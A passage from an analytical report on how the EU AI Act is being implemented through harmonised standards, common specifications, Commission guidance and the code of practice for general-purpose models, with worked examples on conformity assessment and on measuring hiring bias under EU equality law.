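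ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, so the contrast is not complete. But its overall purpose is to help an organisation manage AI responsibly while pursuing its own goals, whereas Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with a particular law. The Commission's decision therefore seems right, even though it added to JTC 21's workload.

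JTC 21 also chose to work separately on other subjects. In 2024 it declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee. As a result, companies selling worldwide may have to follow two sets of standards. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards reuse international clauses wherever possible and add their own text only where EU law requires something different. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 could then presumably keep many of its procedures.

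### Testing a product or prescribing a process

Some technical standards, such as the toy standard, describe how to measure a property of a product. Others prescribe a process that a company must follow while it develops and sells the product. The draft on computer vision, which contains methods for evaluating accuracy, belongs mainly to the first type. EN 18286 belongs to the second, and a standard on risk management is also largely about process.

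A provider can follow a process standard perfectly and still sell a poor system. Two makers of exam-scoring software could both pass an inspection that checked only their procedures, records and staff training, even if one system made five times as many errors as the other.

There are nevertheless good reasons to regulate the process. Bisconti and Galisai point out that providers often update their models and that the conditions in which people use them change. A duty to keep monitoring the system therefore remains useful even if a test done before the sale becomes outdated. The harm may also depend on the people and equipment around the system. If software predicts machine failures, for example, the danger depends on how maintenance staff respond and whether they have learned to ignore warnings after frequent false alarms.

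Since high-risk uses are too varied for a single pass mark, Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers. General standards would define test methods and the evidence providers must keep, and "profiles" would set pass marks for particular sectors.

For example, a general robustness standard could describe how to test a system on unfamiliar data. A profile for emergency triage could set a minimum sensitivity (the share of emergencies that the system recognises) and a minimum specificity (the share of other cases that it treats as less urgent). It could also require the system's confidence estimates to be equally reliable for different demographic groups. A profile for railways would use the same test methods with different limits.

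This resembles the combination of general and specialised standards that Tamponi and colleagues favour, and is probably the best available way to handle the variety of high-risk uses. But JTC 21's main drafts contain little specialised material. The computer vision documents cover a technique used in different sectors, such as hospitals and car factories. A planned report on risk management in critical digital infrastructure comes closer to a sector profile, though it is only guidance. Providers of exam-scoring software may therefore still have to choose their own error rates after JTC 21 finishes its current programme.

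### Missed deadlines

The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025, and JTC 21 did not finish any of the standards by then. The second request set a deadline of August 2026, which EN 18286 met by a few weeks. Most of the others cannot have met it, because they were still drafts in July.

The committee's secretariat gave its reasons to national officials in a September 2025 presentation, which the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The standards are technically complex and the first of their kind. The experts have to reach a consensus among companies, researchers, consumer groups and others, which takes time. Many of those who joined had never drafted a standard before.

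Rewriting must have added to the delay. The Commission's review found faults in February 2025, two months before the original deadline. In June, the committee balloted internally on two drafts, one of them on quality management. According to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter August 2025* (2025), both drew many comments, which the experts had to address in further meetings.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published after a successful public enquiry without a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, and JTC 21 would start preparing a revision as soon as they were published.

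Skipping the formal vote saves months but removes national bodies' last chance to reject a text. Revising the text later only partly solves this, because companies may already have built their procedures around the first version. The shortcut will probably remain in use after the emergency, because CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes plans to make it the normal route for European standards, with a formal vote only where the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry.

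The Commission also proposed a new standardisation regulation in October 2026 to replace the one from 2012, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that welcomed the proposal. Its aims include speeding up standards development and giving smaller companies a stronger voice (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal, so it is unlikely to help with the first AI standards.

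### How the delay changed the law

The secretariat said in a presentation in September 2025 that it expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, so even if the secretariat had kept to this schedule, providers would have had almost no time to read the standards, let alone change their systems.

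Two months later, the Commission proposed postponing the requirements until standards and other support were available (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Parliament and the Council accepted the postponement but chose fixed dates, the first of which is 2 December 2027.

Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also avoid a conflict of interest, since some of the companies whose experts write the standards would have benefited from a delay. But the requirements will now apply even if the standards are not ready.

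EN 18286 gives a rough idea of whether the standards will be ready in time. It became applicable just under a year after its public enquiry began. At the same speed, the risk management standard, whose German draft appeared in May 2026, would be ready for use in about May 2027, seven months before the first deadline. A draft that entered its enquiry in early December 2026 would be ready only in late November 2027, days before the requirements start to apply. Skipping the formal vote would shorten these times, while an unfavourable assessment by the Commission would lengthen them. If a standard is late or inadequate, the Commission can issue guidance or write common specifications, though in February 2026 it was not planning to write common specifications.

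### What compliance costs

The Commission estimates that complying with the Act adds between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, an article on an AI news site. The range gives a useful order of magnitude, but it can mislead because companies incur some costs only once and others for each system.

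Most of the cost of a quality management system is fixed per company, however many AI systems the company has. If setting one up costs €300,000 (an invented figure), a company with 20 high-risk systems pays €15,000 per system, while a start-up with a single product has to recover the full €300,000 from that product. Article 17 reduces the difference a little by allowing smaller providers to adapt the quality management system to their size, as long as it still protects people to the level the Act requires.

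A standard can lower these costs by saving each company the work of inventing its own method. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. But a late standard can raise costs. A company that designs its own procedures in 2026 may have to redo some of them in 2027, and one that waits for the standard may have too little time to comply. Both problems are harder for small companies, which have fewer staff to spare.

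### Expertise and speed

The best reason for leaving the detail to standards bodies is that legislators lack the knowledge to supply it. A parliament can require recruitment software to be accurate, but engineers who test such software every week know better how many job applications a test should use. The Commission helps to pay for the time they spend on standards. The StandICT.eu project alone has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, not all of whom work on AI.

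Shared methods make results comparable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would have to judge each one from scratch. Where European standards match international ones, a company can use the same tests in several markets.

CEN and CENELEC took more than three years from the first request to the first adopted standard, whereas Parliament and the Council amended the Act in about eight months. Critics of the method can cite this difference, though the comparison is somewhat unfair. The amendments mainly moved deadlines, simplified duties and added bans, which is easier than working out how to measure robustness, and legislators who tried to do that would have needed many of the same experts. But supporters often claim that standards bodies can keep up with technology better than legislators can, and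 JTC 21 has not yet shown this for AI. Its first revisions will be a better test because the committee will no longer have to start from nothing.

Slow standard-setting harms some standards more than others. Instructions to keep records and investigate complaints will still make sense in five years, so EN 18286 should remain useful. But a list of attacks that a provider must test its system against could be out of date within months. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that, instead of listing attacks, standards could require collections of tests to be updated regularly. JTC 21 would then not have to revise the standard for every new attack, but somebody would still have to decide which attacks to add. If the provider decides, the standard again lets it choose how strictly to test its own system.

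## Presumption of conformity and its substitutes

Article 40 of the AI Act gives a provider that follows EN 18286 a presumption of conformity, which a provider with equally good procedures of its own does not get. Most of the standards that could confer this presumption don't exist yet, so providers also have to consider the alternatives, which are weaker or unused.

### What Article 40 gives a provider

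Under Article 40, high-risk systems and general-purpose models that follow all or part of a cited standard are presumed to conform, but only to the requirements that the standard covers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*, with the 2026 amendments).

A harmonised standard provides a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), published by the British standards body BSI on 23 July 2026 to announce the UK edition of EN 18286, described the standard as providing that presumption before it did. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) noted that the Commission was expected to cite the standard later in the year. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a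 news item on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

Adam Leon Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* why a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it has been cited. In theory, a standards body could adopt a blank or plainly wrong document, and it would still be a harmonised standard if the Commission had requested it. The citation shows that the Commission has checked the text. A company that believed BSI in July was probably not harmed, because the requirements for high-risk systems did not apply yet, but the same mistake in 2028 could leave a provider without the legal protection its whole compliance file was based on.

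The presumption covers one requirement at a time. EN 18286 concerns quality management under Article 17, so a maker of recruitment software that follows it still has to show by other means that its software is accurate and its data are representative. A standard can extend the presumption by making another document indispensable, in which case following that document also counts. Smith notes that the draft of EN 18286 deliberately avoided such references and used tables to point to related standards. Companies could therefore choose their own technical methods but had more to prove.

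For high-risk systems, the first paragraph of Article 40 grants a presumption only for the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, so the paragraph, read literally, gives EN 18286 no effect. However, a passage the EU added to Article 40 in 2026 refers to a presumption for both sections, and the Commission evidently takes the broader view, since it cited the standard. A court would probably agree, but nobody has tested the point.

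### Who has to prove what

Suppose a future standard on accuracy requires recruitment software to sort at least 90% of 1,000 test applications correctly. A provider that follows it only has to show that it ran the test properly and passed. An authority that still thinks the software is too inaccurate must explain why.

A provider that uses its own method must also explain why it chose those applications, why 90% is enough for this use, and how the result satisfies Article 15. It may rely on an international standard, an industry guide or a document it wrote itself, but it must explain in its own documentation how that source relates to the Act.

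An authority can rebut the presumption in several ways. It can show that the provider did not follow the standard, for instance because it tested the software on only 300 applications instead of 1,000. It can show that the problem lies outside what the standard covers, for instance when the standard covers overall accuracy but the software is easy to hack. Or it can show that the software breaches the Act even though the provider followed the standard in full, perhaps because the test applications all came from one profession.

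In that last case the standard is at fault. If the provider does not correct the problem and the authority has to restrict the system, Article 79 requires the authority to report the shortcoming. The Commission may then limit or withdraw the citation. The presumption saves a provider work, but it does not prevent intervention against a harmful system. Under Article 82, the authority must require the provider to act if a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system complies fully with the Act.

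### One provider's route to the market

For some systems, a cited standard also determines who carries out the conformity assessment. Suppose a company wants to sell museums an installation that reads visitors' facial expressions and changes a film to match. The Act's ban on emotion recognition does not cover museum audiences, but the Act still classifies this use as high-risk, in the area of biometrics. From 2 December 2027, the company will therefore need a conformity assessment under Article 43 before it sells the installation.

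If the company has fully applied cited standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, it may assess the installation itself under the Act's internal control procedure. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that it developed the system and plans to monitor it as documented. No outsider has to review the documentation before the sale.

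Without such standards, the company must go to a notified body. The same applies if it has followed only part of a standard, even though Article 40 grants a presumption for that part. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for further tests or run its own, and it can access the training data where necessary. If satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years and audits the company periodically. The company has to report planned changes to the system, because the certificate may not cover the changed version.

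After either procedure, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database. Visitors cannot tell from the marking alone whether an outside body has examined the installation.

If the requirements applied today, the company would have to use a notified body. Internal control for biometric systems depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15, and the only cited standard concerns quality management. If JTC 21 were delayed, every provider of these systems would have to use a notified body.

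In the other seven areas of Annex III, which include exam-scoring and recruitment software, makers assess their own systems whether or not they use a standard. The European Union's amending law confirms that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list that can need a notified body. The Commission may extend the requirement to other areas by delegated act.

For regulated products, such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the existing product law and adds the AI requirements to it. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check by applying harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make explicit that a manufacturer keeps this option when the product includes a high-risk AI system, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Assessors already working under the product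 laws may also check AI systems if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

If a system that the AI Office supervises needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which passes the work to a notified body. The provider pays the fee.

Self-assessment is linked to standards because a standard that specifies the test and the pass mark leaves a company less room to judge its own product generously. This works only if the standard is exact. If it let the museum company choose its own pass mark, it would remove the outside check and put little in its place.

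### A self-certified emotion recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) gives an idea of what self-assessment can and cannot find in almost exactly this kind of product. The study assessed the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which viewers' expressions change the course of a film. Since no harmonised standards were available, it used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

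They first rebuilt the original software, which sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, whereas guessing would give about 25% if the four emotions were equally common. Technical tests revealed a weakness that the documentation had not shown. The model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely more than if it had given all four emotions the same probability. Another measure, entropy, gives the same picture. For four options it is highest when all are equally probable, at

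ln 4 ≈ 1.386,

and the model scored 1.38.

The researchers then built a larger model, added images, and labelled the faces by gender, race and age to compare groups. Accuracy rose to 68.2%, above the assessment's minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded that the new system met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions.

| Group | Accuracy of the improved system |
|---|---|
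| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| Caucasian | Nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| People aged 70 or over | 45.6% |

The process clearly improved the software, but it also shows how much depends on who sets the criteria. The system is wrong more often than right about people over 70, yet it passed the fairness assessment. Autischer and colleagues disclose this gap and explain that they found no further training images and that older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that the gap would have to be fixed before the system was put to other uses. A notified body might have accepted this explanation, or it might have objected that museums may have many visitors over 70.

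The researchers counted the increase in average confidence to 78.7% as an improvement. But a model with that average confidence should be right about 78.7% of the time, and this one is right 68.2% of the time. It has gone from underconfident to overconfident, which could mislead anyone who relied on its scores. A precise standard could require providers to compare a model's average confidence with its accuracy.

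Autischer and colleagues stress that passing the catalogue does not amount to compliance with the Act. A company selling this system under the Act's requirements would also need an assessment by a notified body, however thorough its self-assessment, until cited standards or common specifications cover Articles 8 to 15. The paper does not discuss this obstacle.

### Is a voluntary standard voluntary?

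Harmonised standards are voluntary in law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that in practice companies can hardly avoid them, because any other way of showing compliance is slower and more expensive. It cites the Court of Justice's 2012 Fra.bo judgment.

Fra.bo was an Italian company that made copper fittings for water pipes. It sold them in Germany with a certificate from the DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water industry. The association then tightened its technical standard by adding a test in which a rubber seal had to withstand hot water for 3,000 hours. Fra.bo did not submit a passing result, and the association refused to extend the certificate. Fra.bo argued that this violated the EU's rules on the free movement of goods. The association replied that those rules bind states, and that it was a private body whose certificate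 was voluntary.

The Court held that the rules on free movement applied to the association because of its position in the German market. German law presumed that certified fittings met the legal requirements, only the association could certify them, and almost all German customers bought only certified fittings. A manufacturer could in theory ask an individual expert to confirm that its product was good enough, but the cost and the lack of a clear procedure made this of little practical use.

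The case involved a national private standard, so it does not establish that harmonised European standards are compulsory. Its reasoning is still useful for the AI Act because it suggests asking what a company would lose by refusing to follow a standard.

The loss could be substantial for the museum company. Suppose, with invented figures, that following the standards costs €80,000, while the company's own equally good method costs €40,000. If a notified body then charges €50,000 and the additional documentation costs €20,000, the company's own method comes to €110,000. The company will therefore follow the standards, which also avoids the wait for an assessor.

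A maker of exam-scoring software would lose less by not following the standard, since it assesses its own product either way. It would avoid the €50,000 fee and might find its own method cheaper, at €60,000. But schools and education ministries may require the standard in their purchasing conditions, as German customers did in effect with copper fittings, and a maker that refused to follow it would then lose the whole sale. Small companies are also less able to defend an unusual method against an authority. Harmonised standards for AI will therefore probably be close to compulsory for biometric systems and some regulated products, while for the other listed uses this will depend on the customers.

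### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write the technical requirements itself. Article 41, which Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024) reproduces, lets it do so by implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes. The Commission must first have requested a standard. In addition, one of the following must be true:

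- No standards body accepted the request.
- The standard is late.
- The standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights.
- The standard does not comply with the request.

Finally, there must be no cited standard for the same requirements, and no prospect of one within a reasonable period.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, and they can also allow a biometric provider to assess its own system. They are harder to depart from, though, because a provider that does so must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Article 40 has no such clause for harmonised standards, so a provider that departs from one only has to meet the Act's requirements. For example, if the Commission set a pass mark of 90% in common specifications, a provider that wanted to use a different test would have to show that it protected people just as well.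 The provider could argue that 85% was "appropriate" for its product if the 90% mark were in a harmonised standard instead.

The Commission has not used this power for AI. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to, because standardisation reflects the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The standards were already late, so one of the alternative conditions was met, but the Commission might have struggled to show that no standard would arrive within a reasonable period.

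The Commission's restraint has practical advantages. Common specifications would draw on many of the same experts who write the harmonised standards. The Commission must also repeal any overlapping parts when it cites a harmonised standard, so companies could have to adapt twice. The case for restraint is weaker for subjects on which JTC 21 makes little progress. If the accuracy standard looks unlikely to be ready before December 2027, even a short set of common specifications for biometric systems would help providers more than waiting longer for the standard, but the Commission would need to start work well before that deadline.

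### Commission guidance

The Commission did tell the Ombudsman that it could fill the gaps with guidance. Guidance is quicker because member states do not vote on it and no standards body has to agree to it. The 2026 amendments rely on it heavily. By 1 August 2027 the Commission should publish guidelines on how to combine the Act with existing product laws. It must also explain which parts of the quality management system smaller companies may simplify.

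The amendments even replaced a binding instrument with guidance. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a mandatory template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale. The Commission must now issue guidance with a voluntary template instead, so that providers can adapt the plan to their own organisation. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the 2 December 2027 deadline that some providers face.

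Commission guidance is not binding, but following it reduces the risk of a fine, because an authority would find it awkward to punish a company for doing what the Commission recommended. Guidance cannot replace a standard under Article 43, however. Even if the Commission published an excellent guide to testing emotion recognition and the museum company followed it in full, the company would still need a notified body.

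### The code of practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament's research service. Providers use a code of practice instead. It covers the duties that became enforceable for these models on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

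The AI Office organised the drafting, and thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. More than 1,000 participants commented, including model developers, civil society groups and researchers. The experts began in September 2024 and published three drafts before the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect. The Commission and the AI Board then found it adequate. The drafters took ten months and worked much faster than JTC 21, but they did not have to satisfy the formal rules for a European standard.

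The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the longest, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

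Each chapter consists of commitments, which state what a signatory undertakes to achieve, and measures, which describe how. Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter is about who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It has three measures:

- Measure 8.1: define and allocate four responsibilities, namely risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.
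- Measure 8.2: give the people concerned appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3: promote a healthy risk culture, so that these people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

In a large company, a board committee might oversee the risks, and the head of research might be responsible for those from new models. A chief risk officer could support and monitor this work, and internal auditors could check whether the whole arrangement functions. The signatory describes the arrangement in the safety framework that another commitment requires.

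On 28 October 2026, almost three months after the duties became enforceable, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report explaining how to interpret the Code's Commitment 8. It examines the ordinary meaning, context and purpose of the words, much as a court would with a statute. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

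The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it finds the greatest need for clarification there, which is surprising, since "healthy risk culture" is much vaguer. A likely reason is that naming four responsibilities raises questions with definite answers, such as whether one person may hold two of them, while readers don't expect a definite answer about what makes a culture healthy. More detail can therefore create more demand for interpretation. The Act's broad duty to mitigate systemic risk has now been elaborated in a code, a commitment, a measure, a report and finally a checklist, which is also not binding.

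Signing the code gives no presumption of conformity. Article 40 reserves that for cited harmonised standards, and the preamble to the 2026 amendments states that codes do not grant one. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, on the ground that the code's legal effect was too limited to need it. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Providers that neither follow the code nor comply with a standard must show that they have adequate means of compliance of their own.

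Suppose a signatory allocates all four responsibilities correctly, but the risk officer has too few staff to examine a new model before its release. If the code carried a presumption of conformity, the company could require the AI Office to explain why following it was not enough. The code carries no such presumption, so the AI Office can directly assess whether the company has met its duties under the Act. In practice the difference may be smaller, because the Commission has declared the code adequate and would have to explain why a company that followed it had still broken the law.

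The lack of a presumption of conformity is easier to defend for a code than it would be for a standard on accuracy. No one can objectively verify compliance with a promise to provide "appropriate" resources, and a presumption based on such promises would protect companies that had only assigned responsibilities on paper. But without the presumption, signatories do much of the work of following a standard and don't get its main legal benefit. They do get a clearer idea of what the AI Office expects, and the Office may treat their efforts favourably.

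### The instruments compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The fourth column covers biometric systems such as emotion recognition, where the need for a notified body can depend on which instrument is chosen.

| Instrument | Author | Legal effect | Can it allow a biometric provider to self-assess? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption for the requirements it covers | Yes, if applied in full and it covers the relevant requirements | EN 18286, on quality management only |
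| Harmonised standard before citation | The same | None; usable as evidence | No | EN 18286 from July to October 2026 |
| Other technical standard | International, national or industry bodies | None; usable as evidence | No | ISO/IEC 42001, among others |
| Common specifications | Commission, with a vote by member states | Presumption; departures must be at least equivalent | Yes, if they cover the relevant requirements | None |
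| Commission guidance | Commission | Not binding; influences authorities | No | Guidelines on the bans; more due in 2027 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts, with the AI Office organising | A way to demonstrate compliance; no presumption | No; it covers models | In use since August 2025 |

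## Non-discrimination written as a rule and as a standard

Fairness is among the hardest of the 2019 principles to turn into law, because people disagree about how to measure it. The Guidelines told developers to avoid unfair bias. The AI Act turned part of that aim into duties about data, but does not specify how differently a hiring tool may treat men and women. Legislators could fill this gap by setting a numerical limit, or a standards body could prescribe a process for every provider to follow, but each method has its own problems.

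### What Article 10 requires

Article 10, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 amendments, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used.

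The article mentions in particular the danger that a system's output can influence its later input. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on the records of successful employees, most of them men. The tool rejects many women, so the company hires fewer of them, and the next version learns from even fewer successful women.

Balanced data do not guarantee equal treatment. A tool might mark applicants down for career gaps, which are more common among women, even if women make up half of its training data. Article 10 sets no limit on differences in the results, and under Article 9 the provider is the first to judge whether the remaining risk of discrimination is acceptable.

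To look for bias, a provider needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 10 originally contained an exception for finding and correcting bias. The EU's amending regulation moved this exception to a new Article 4a, which already applies so that providers can prepare. Providers may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must also keep the data secure, share them with nobody, and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

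The amendments extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but did not require them to look for bias. A provider that wants to compare ethnic groups must meet all the conditions of Article 4a, but it can compare men and women without relying on that article because sex is not one of the specially protected categories.

### A numerical limit

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline for hiring tests and other selection procedures. If the selection rate for one sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence that the procedure harms the group with the lower rate. The guideline is a rule of thumb, and an employer can still defend the procedure. The EU could turn it into a prescriptive rule banning the sale of any hiring tool that selects one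 sex at less than 80% of the rate for the other.

An inspector would need only one calculation:

ratio = selection rate for women ÷ selection rate for men.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool selects 200 men and 150 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails. If the provider adjusts the tool so that it selects 165 women, the ratio rises to 0.825 and the tool passes. The provider knows the target before starting work, and the authority needs no expert to check the result.

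But a tool can pass and still treat qualified women worse. Suppose 400 of the men and 400 of the women can do the job well. The passing tool selects 180 of these men and 140 of these women, so a qualified man has a 45% chance of selection and a qualified woman 35%. The provider's adjustment may not have helped any qualified women. If the failing version also selected 140 qualified women, all 15 of the additional women are unqualified.

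The rule can also fail a tool that treats equally qualified people alike. Suppose the job requires an engineering degree, which 400 of the men but only 300 of the women have. A tool that selects half of the engineers of each sex, and nobody else, selects 200 men and 150 women, the same totals as before, so it fails too. Whether the employer really needs engineers is a fair question, but the ratio does not help answer it.

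When few people apply, a tool can also fail the four-fifths test by chance. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the tool selects 4 men and 3 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. Even if every applicant had the same 20% chance of selection, the women's rate would fall below four-fifths of the men's about 36% of the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

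Legislators could correct some of these faults by requiring a minimum number of test cases, limiting the comparison to qualified applicants, and allowing an exception for job requirements that the employer can justify. A minimum number is easy to write down, but deciding who is "qualified" and what an employer can "justify" still requires judgement. If the provider identifies qualified people from old performance reviews, and the managers who wrote them underrated women, the count of 400 qualified women is too low.

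### Why EU equality law sets no number

EU equality law has dealt with unequal outcomes in hiring for decades without a fixed threshold. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) describes how courts decide these cases. Most cases about AI are likely to involve indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Claimants must show that harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. The defendant can then dispute the link with the protected characteristic, or show that the criterion is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

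The Court of Justice uses phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" to describe the disparity it looks for, and only occasionally gives figures. In one case it was enough that 80% of the people affected were women. In another, an adviser to the Court thought 60% would probably be too low. A smaller disparity can be enough if it has persisted for a long time, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted a smaller disparity where the group is a minority such as the Roma.

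The Court is also inconsistent about which people to count, and has sometimes counted only those whom a criterion disadvantages. The hiring tool that failed the four-fifths rule rejected 850 women and 800 men. Women made up about 52% of the people it rejected, so the tool would not look suspicious by the 80% figure.

In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court considered a British rule under which employees needed two years in a job before they could complain of unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court regarded the difference as too small to show indirect discrimination. The four-fifths rule gives the same answer, since the ratio of the two rates is 0.89. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women did not meet the condition, so women were about 38% more likely to go without protection. Somebody has to decide whether to compare the people who benefit or the people who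 lose out, and a numerical rule fixes that choice in advance for every case.

Wachter and colleagues think the courts' flexibility is deliberate and mostly desirable. How much disparity is too much depends on the kind of harm, the group affected and the country's history of injustice. Requiring statistics could also start what one adviser to the Court called a "battle of numbers", which the party with better experts would win. Some discrimination is obvious without statistics. When a German state gave preference to applicants who had done military service, the Court did not need figures, because only men had to serve.

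The same flexibility causes problems when software makes the selection. A rejected applicant may see that a company employs hardly any women, but usually cannot see how a tool ranked everyone else. Developers can also choose whichever measure makes their product look best. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for judges. It compares a group's share of rejections with its share of acceptances among applicants who are alike in some relevant way.

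For the hiring tool that passed the four-fifths rule, women make up 45% of those selected and 51% of those rejected. Among qualified applicants, the figures are 44% and 54%. The disadvantage is larger in the second comparison because it excludes the unqualified women who improved the overall result. The statistic has no pass mark, so courts can use it as consistent evidence but must still decide whether the disparity is unlawful. Somebody also has to choose which characteristics make two applicants comparable.

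### A process for managing bias

A process standard avoids the question of the right number by regulating how providers deal with bias. In its simplest form, it might require a provider to:

1. choose a measure of fairness
2. justify the choice for the intended use
3. test the tool against a limit set beforehand
4. record the results
5. correct the tool if it exceeds the limit, and test it again.

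JTC 21 is writing a standard on bias, prEN 18283. CEN's draft has an edition dated November 2026. If it moves as quickly as EN 18286 did, it will be ready for use in the autumn of 2027, weeks before the duties in Article 10 begin to apply. According to its public summary, the standard defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias, and covers both bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm's design. The summary mentions no maximum difference between groups.

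The draft also covers bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer, judged by what they specified for the system. Engineers have good reason to use this word, since every selection tool has to prefer some applicants to others, and "unwanted" separates mistakes from the tool's purpose. However, indirect discrimination does not depend on what anyone wanted, so a tool that penalises career breaks may be unlawful even if the provider and the employer are content with it. The phrase "in the context of the AI Act", also in the summary, suggests that the specification cannot override the law, but the final text should make this explicit.

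Some existing documents give an idea of what such a process can involve. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on bias, describes several fairness measures, including "demographic parity", which compares selection rates among all applicants, as the four-fifths guideline does, and "equality of opportunity", which compares them among qualified applicants. A technical specification by ISO/IEC (2024) sets out steps for treating bias from the first plans for a system until its retirement. These include identifying stakeholders and setting acceptance criteria early, so that a provider cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

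A provider that follows such a process carefully still has a lot of freedom. Suppose two companies test their tools on the same 2,000 applicants. Company A chooses demographic parity, with a minimum ratio of 0.8. It explains that employers want balanced shortlists and that records of who is qualified may be biased. Company B chooses equality of opportunity, with a maximum gap of 5 percentage points, because it believes equally qualified applicants should have equal chances.

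| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected, out of 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Women selected, out of 1,000 | 165 | 155 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| Qualified men selected, out of 400 | 180 (45%) | 160 (40%) |
| Qualified women selected, out of 400 | 140 (35%) | 152 (38%) |
| Unqualified men selected, out of 600 | 20 (3.3%) | 40 (6.7%) |
| Unqualified women selected, out of 600 | 25 (4.2%) | 3 (0.5%) |

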